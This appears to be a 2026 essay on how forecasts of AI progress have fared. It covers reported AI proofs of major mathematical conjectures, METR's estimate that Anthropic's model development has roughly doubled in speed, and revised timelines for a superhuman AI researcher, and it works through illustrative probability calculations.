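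Slow adoption, weak links, a small total gain and the early years of an explosion would all produce figures like these. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model based on private business, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which some tasks always need people. Labour's share of output may give an earlier clue, because in their model it falls to zero under full automation. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it had been falling for many years before modern AI.

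The version based on the computer industry is much easier to test, because it has growth passing 6% a year by 2030.

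## What forecasters expected and what they expect now

Forecasts about AI and economic growth will take years to test, but the proofs of 2026 have already settled several older forecasts about machine mathematics.

### Past forecasts of machine mathematics

In 1958 two pioneers of AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some reason for optimism, because their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. But people already knew those theorems, and new ones turned out to be far harder. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture about the axioms of Boolean algebra that Herbert Robbins had made in the 1930s.

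The Robbins conjecture may not have been important enough, but a clearer success came in May 2026, when an AI disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that if humans had written a paper with this proof, it would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

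AI researchers later made the opposite mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023, and about 250 answered each question about a particular task. Combined, they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals by 2045, and of solving long-standing problems by 2050. Their examples included the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey.

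| Forecast | Expected date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: an important new theorem | By 1968 | 1996 or May 2026 | 28 or 58 years too early |
| AI researchers, 2023: theorems for top journals | 2045 (even odds) | May 2026 | 19 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2023: a long-standing problem | 2050 (even odds) | November 2026 | 24 years too late |

A date with even odds allows for earlier success, and survey answers depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better than people, respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put even odds 34 years away. But even halving the 27-year forecast for solving a long-standing problem would have given 2037. The researchers also seem to have been wrong about the order in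 which AI would gain abilities, since they expected it to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove publishable theorems.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) were less pessimistic. In June 2026 their median date for an AI to settle a Millennium Prize problem was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. Only 17 people had made a forecast. A proof counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the first condition because Alpöge guided much of the work, so the question is still open.

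AI may have solved a second Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Ashish K. (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, counts it among the problems AI has solved, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists the result as not yet confirmed.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich came close to describing the Riemann proof in advance. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (Kontorovich, 2023), he imagined an AI giving a million-line proof that nobody could understand. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines. He also suggested that another AI might explain such a proof to people.

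AI progress hasn't been steady since 2023, which partly explains why the surveyed researchers were so far off. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, including an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first came out a year after the survey, so a forecaster extending the 2023 trend would have missed the acceleration.

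### What sceptics said would change their minds

In 2025 a sceptic of near-term AGI argued on an online forum that the missing evidence was AI systems coming up with new, correct ideas on their own in fields such as science, medicine and economics. The sceptic wouldn't count helping people search the literature, but would accept a model that could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs when told to.

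OpenAI's October release comes very close to that. People chose the problems, but the proofs are new, and most of them came from a single prompt.

AI has mostly yet to meet the sceptic's wider test of producing new ideas across many fields. The best candidate in biology is the enzyme system that Claude found in DNA databases, but biologists dispute how much people guided that search. Someone who set this test in 2025 should now accept that AI can do original work in mathematics, but could reasonably still doubt that it can do so in other fields. The sceptic had allowed for this outcome, suggesting that AI might transform mathematical research, as AlphaFold transformed the study of protein shapes, while having little effect on other fields.

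The same sceptic said an AI that behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat would be more persuasive than one that did mathematics. An AI could not pass that test by proving theorems, so the results of 2026 have no bearing on it.

The sceptic's opponent in the debate was also too cautious, giving AI a 60% chance of producing proofs good enough for a mid-ranking journal within six or seven years. AI produced them in less than one year. The mathematician who praised the unit-distance proof did better, betting in May that progress was not about to level off. The October release followed.

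People can also overcorrect. *Calabi-Yau at 50* estimates that AI can solve 90% of well-defined research problems by itself. But the same paper counts only ten solutions among the 49 open problems that Epoch AI maintains as a test. AI found five of those solutions without human help, which is about 10% of the 49 problems and close to the 9% of problems for which OpenAI released a result in October.

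### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

Forecasts about AI research itself have changed the most since the summer. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

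The published estimate relies on test scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

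METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

We can also infer little about science or business from the estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model's scores on such tasks can rise twice as fast without laboratories making twice as many discoveries or firms doubling their savings.

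In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing and better methods. If the two had contributed equally, and computing kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

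Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing. Tripling output with the same computing then requires nine times as much labour. She puts the range at four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

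If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast would only double the speed of progress, even in a field where experiments run on computer chips. A biologist whose experiments depend on living cells would probably gain less from the same speedup.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, noting that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

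The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its dates within a week. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had hardly moved. Even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group now derives that 1.7 figure from METR's report.

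In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. Their methods give these dates for the AI researcher:

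| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the gain to software research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

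The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods are not independent, and several rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own data. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't establish why their earlier model had been wrong, and they published quickly and warned that there might be errors.

A superhuman AI researcher would do an AI company's research, which is much narrower than transforming science and business. The forecast about virtually all tasks is closer to that broader change, but it covers what AI could do, not whether hospitals and factories will have adopted it.

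### Multiplying the chances

One way to forecast the whole claim is to estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply. Suppose the claim needs these four things by 2040, with chances chosen only for illustration:

1. AI does most kinds of mathematical research with little guidance (0.9).
2. If so, it is about as good at building scientific models (0.7).
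3. If both hold, experiments confirm enough of the models to speed up several sciences (0.5).
4. If all three hold, firms and hospitals use the results widely enough to raise national output noticeably (0.5).

The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1575, or about 16%. Raising each chance by 0.1 nearly doubles the result to 29%, and lowering each by 0.1 roughly halves it to 8%.

A bigger danger is that people tend to judge each step without really assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, which makes the overall estimate too low if the steps share a cause. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. Surviving the first few stages showed that he had strong support, which also helped him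 through the rest.

For AI, the shared cause could be whether its abilities are general. Suppose there is an even chance that they are, and that the four steps have these chances in each case:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities are general | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 69% |
| Abilities are narrow | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35% |

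The average chances of the four steps are the same as before, but the chance that all four succeed is 35%, more than twice the 16% that comes from multiplying the averages. If the first three steps succeed, AI's abilities are almost certainly general, so the chance that the fourth succeeds is about 81%. A forecaster who multiplied the correct conditional chances (about 90%, 73%, 66% and 81%) would also have got 35%.

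The product also leaves out other routes to the same benefits, such as specialised systems like AlphaFold. If these had a 30% chance of producing the benefits when the chain fails, the total chance of the benefits would be 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.3, or about 41%. The chance that the claim about mathematics is true would still be 16%.

### What the surprise in mathematics implies for slower fields

Mathematics is an extreme case, so the 24-year error in forecasting it is a poor guide to how far other forecasts should be brought forward. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says that AI has affected no area of science more than mathematics.

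AI has also improved fastest at work that a computer can check. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI can complete in half of its attempts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected the time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's usual tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

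In November METR added more tasks that need judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cast some doubt on the AI Futures Project's forecast, which partly extrapolates research taste. But METR tested only public models, and the companies have stronger ones.

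A simple calculation shows how a forecaster might combine the two kinds of evidence. The numbers are again invented. The two columns of chances show how likely each result would be if the view on the left were true.

| View of AI | Belief before 2026 | Chance of 2026's proofs | Belief after the proofs | Chance of METR's result on judgement | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving slowly everywhere | 50% | 1% | 5% | 80% | 8% |
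| Improving fast only where checking is easy | 30% | 20% | 57% | 60% | 75% |
| Improving fast everywhere | 20% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 17% |

The proofs nearly rule out the first view, but they don't favor either of the other two, because they were equally likely under both. METR's result favors the second view over the third, and in this example it lowers the third view's probability to where it started. Strong results on work that can't be easily checked would raise that probability again.

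Some forecasts from the 2023 survey should therefore move much more than others. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to work out the equations of an unfamiliar virtual world by 2035. That date should probably move a lot, because a computer can test such equations in seconds. The 2040 forecast for wiring a house should move much less, since the task requires robots.

A forecaster can split the time needed for a new medicine into research and trials. Someone who in 2023 allowed 12 years for research and five for trials would have expected the drug in 2040. If AI halved the research time, the date would move to 2034, and even with no research time at all, the trials would last until 2028. It also takes longer to find out whether such a forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project had reason to revise its dates after three months, but someone forecasting the result of a five-year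 trial may have to wait until it ends.
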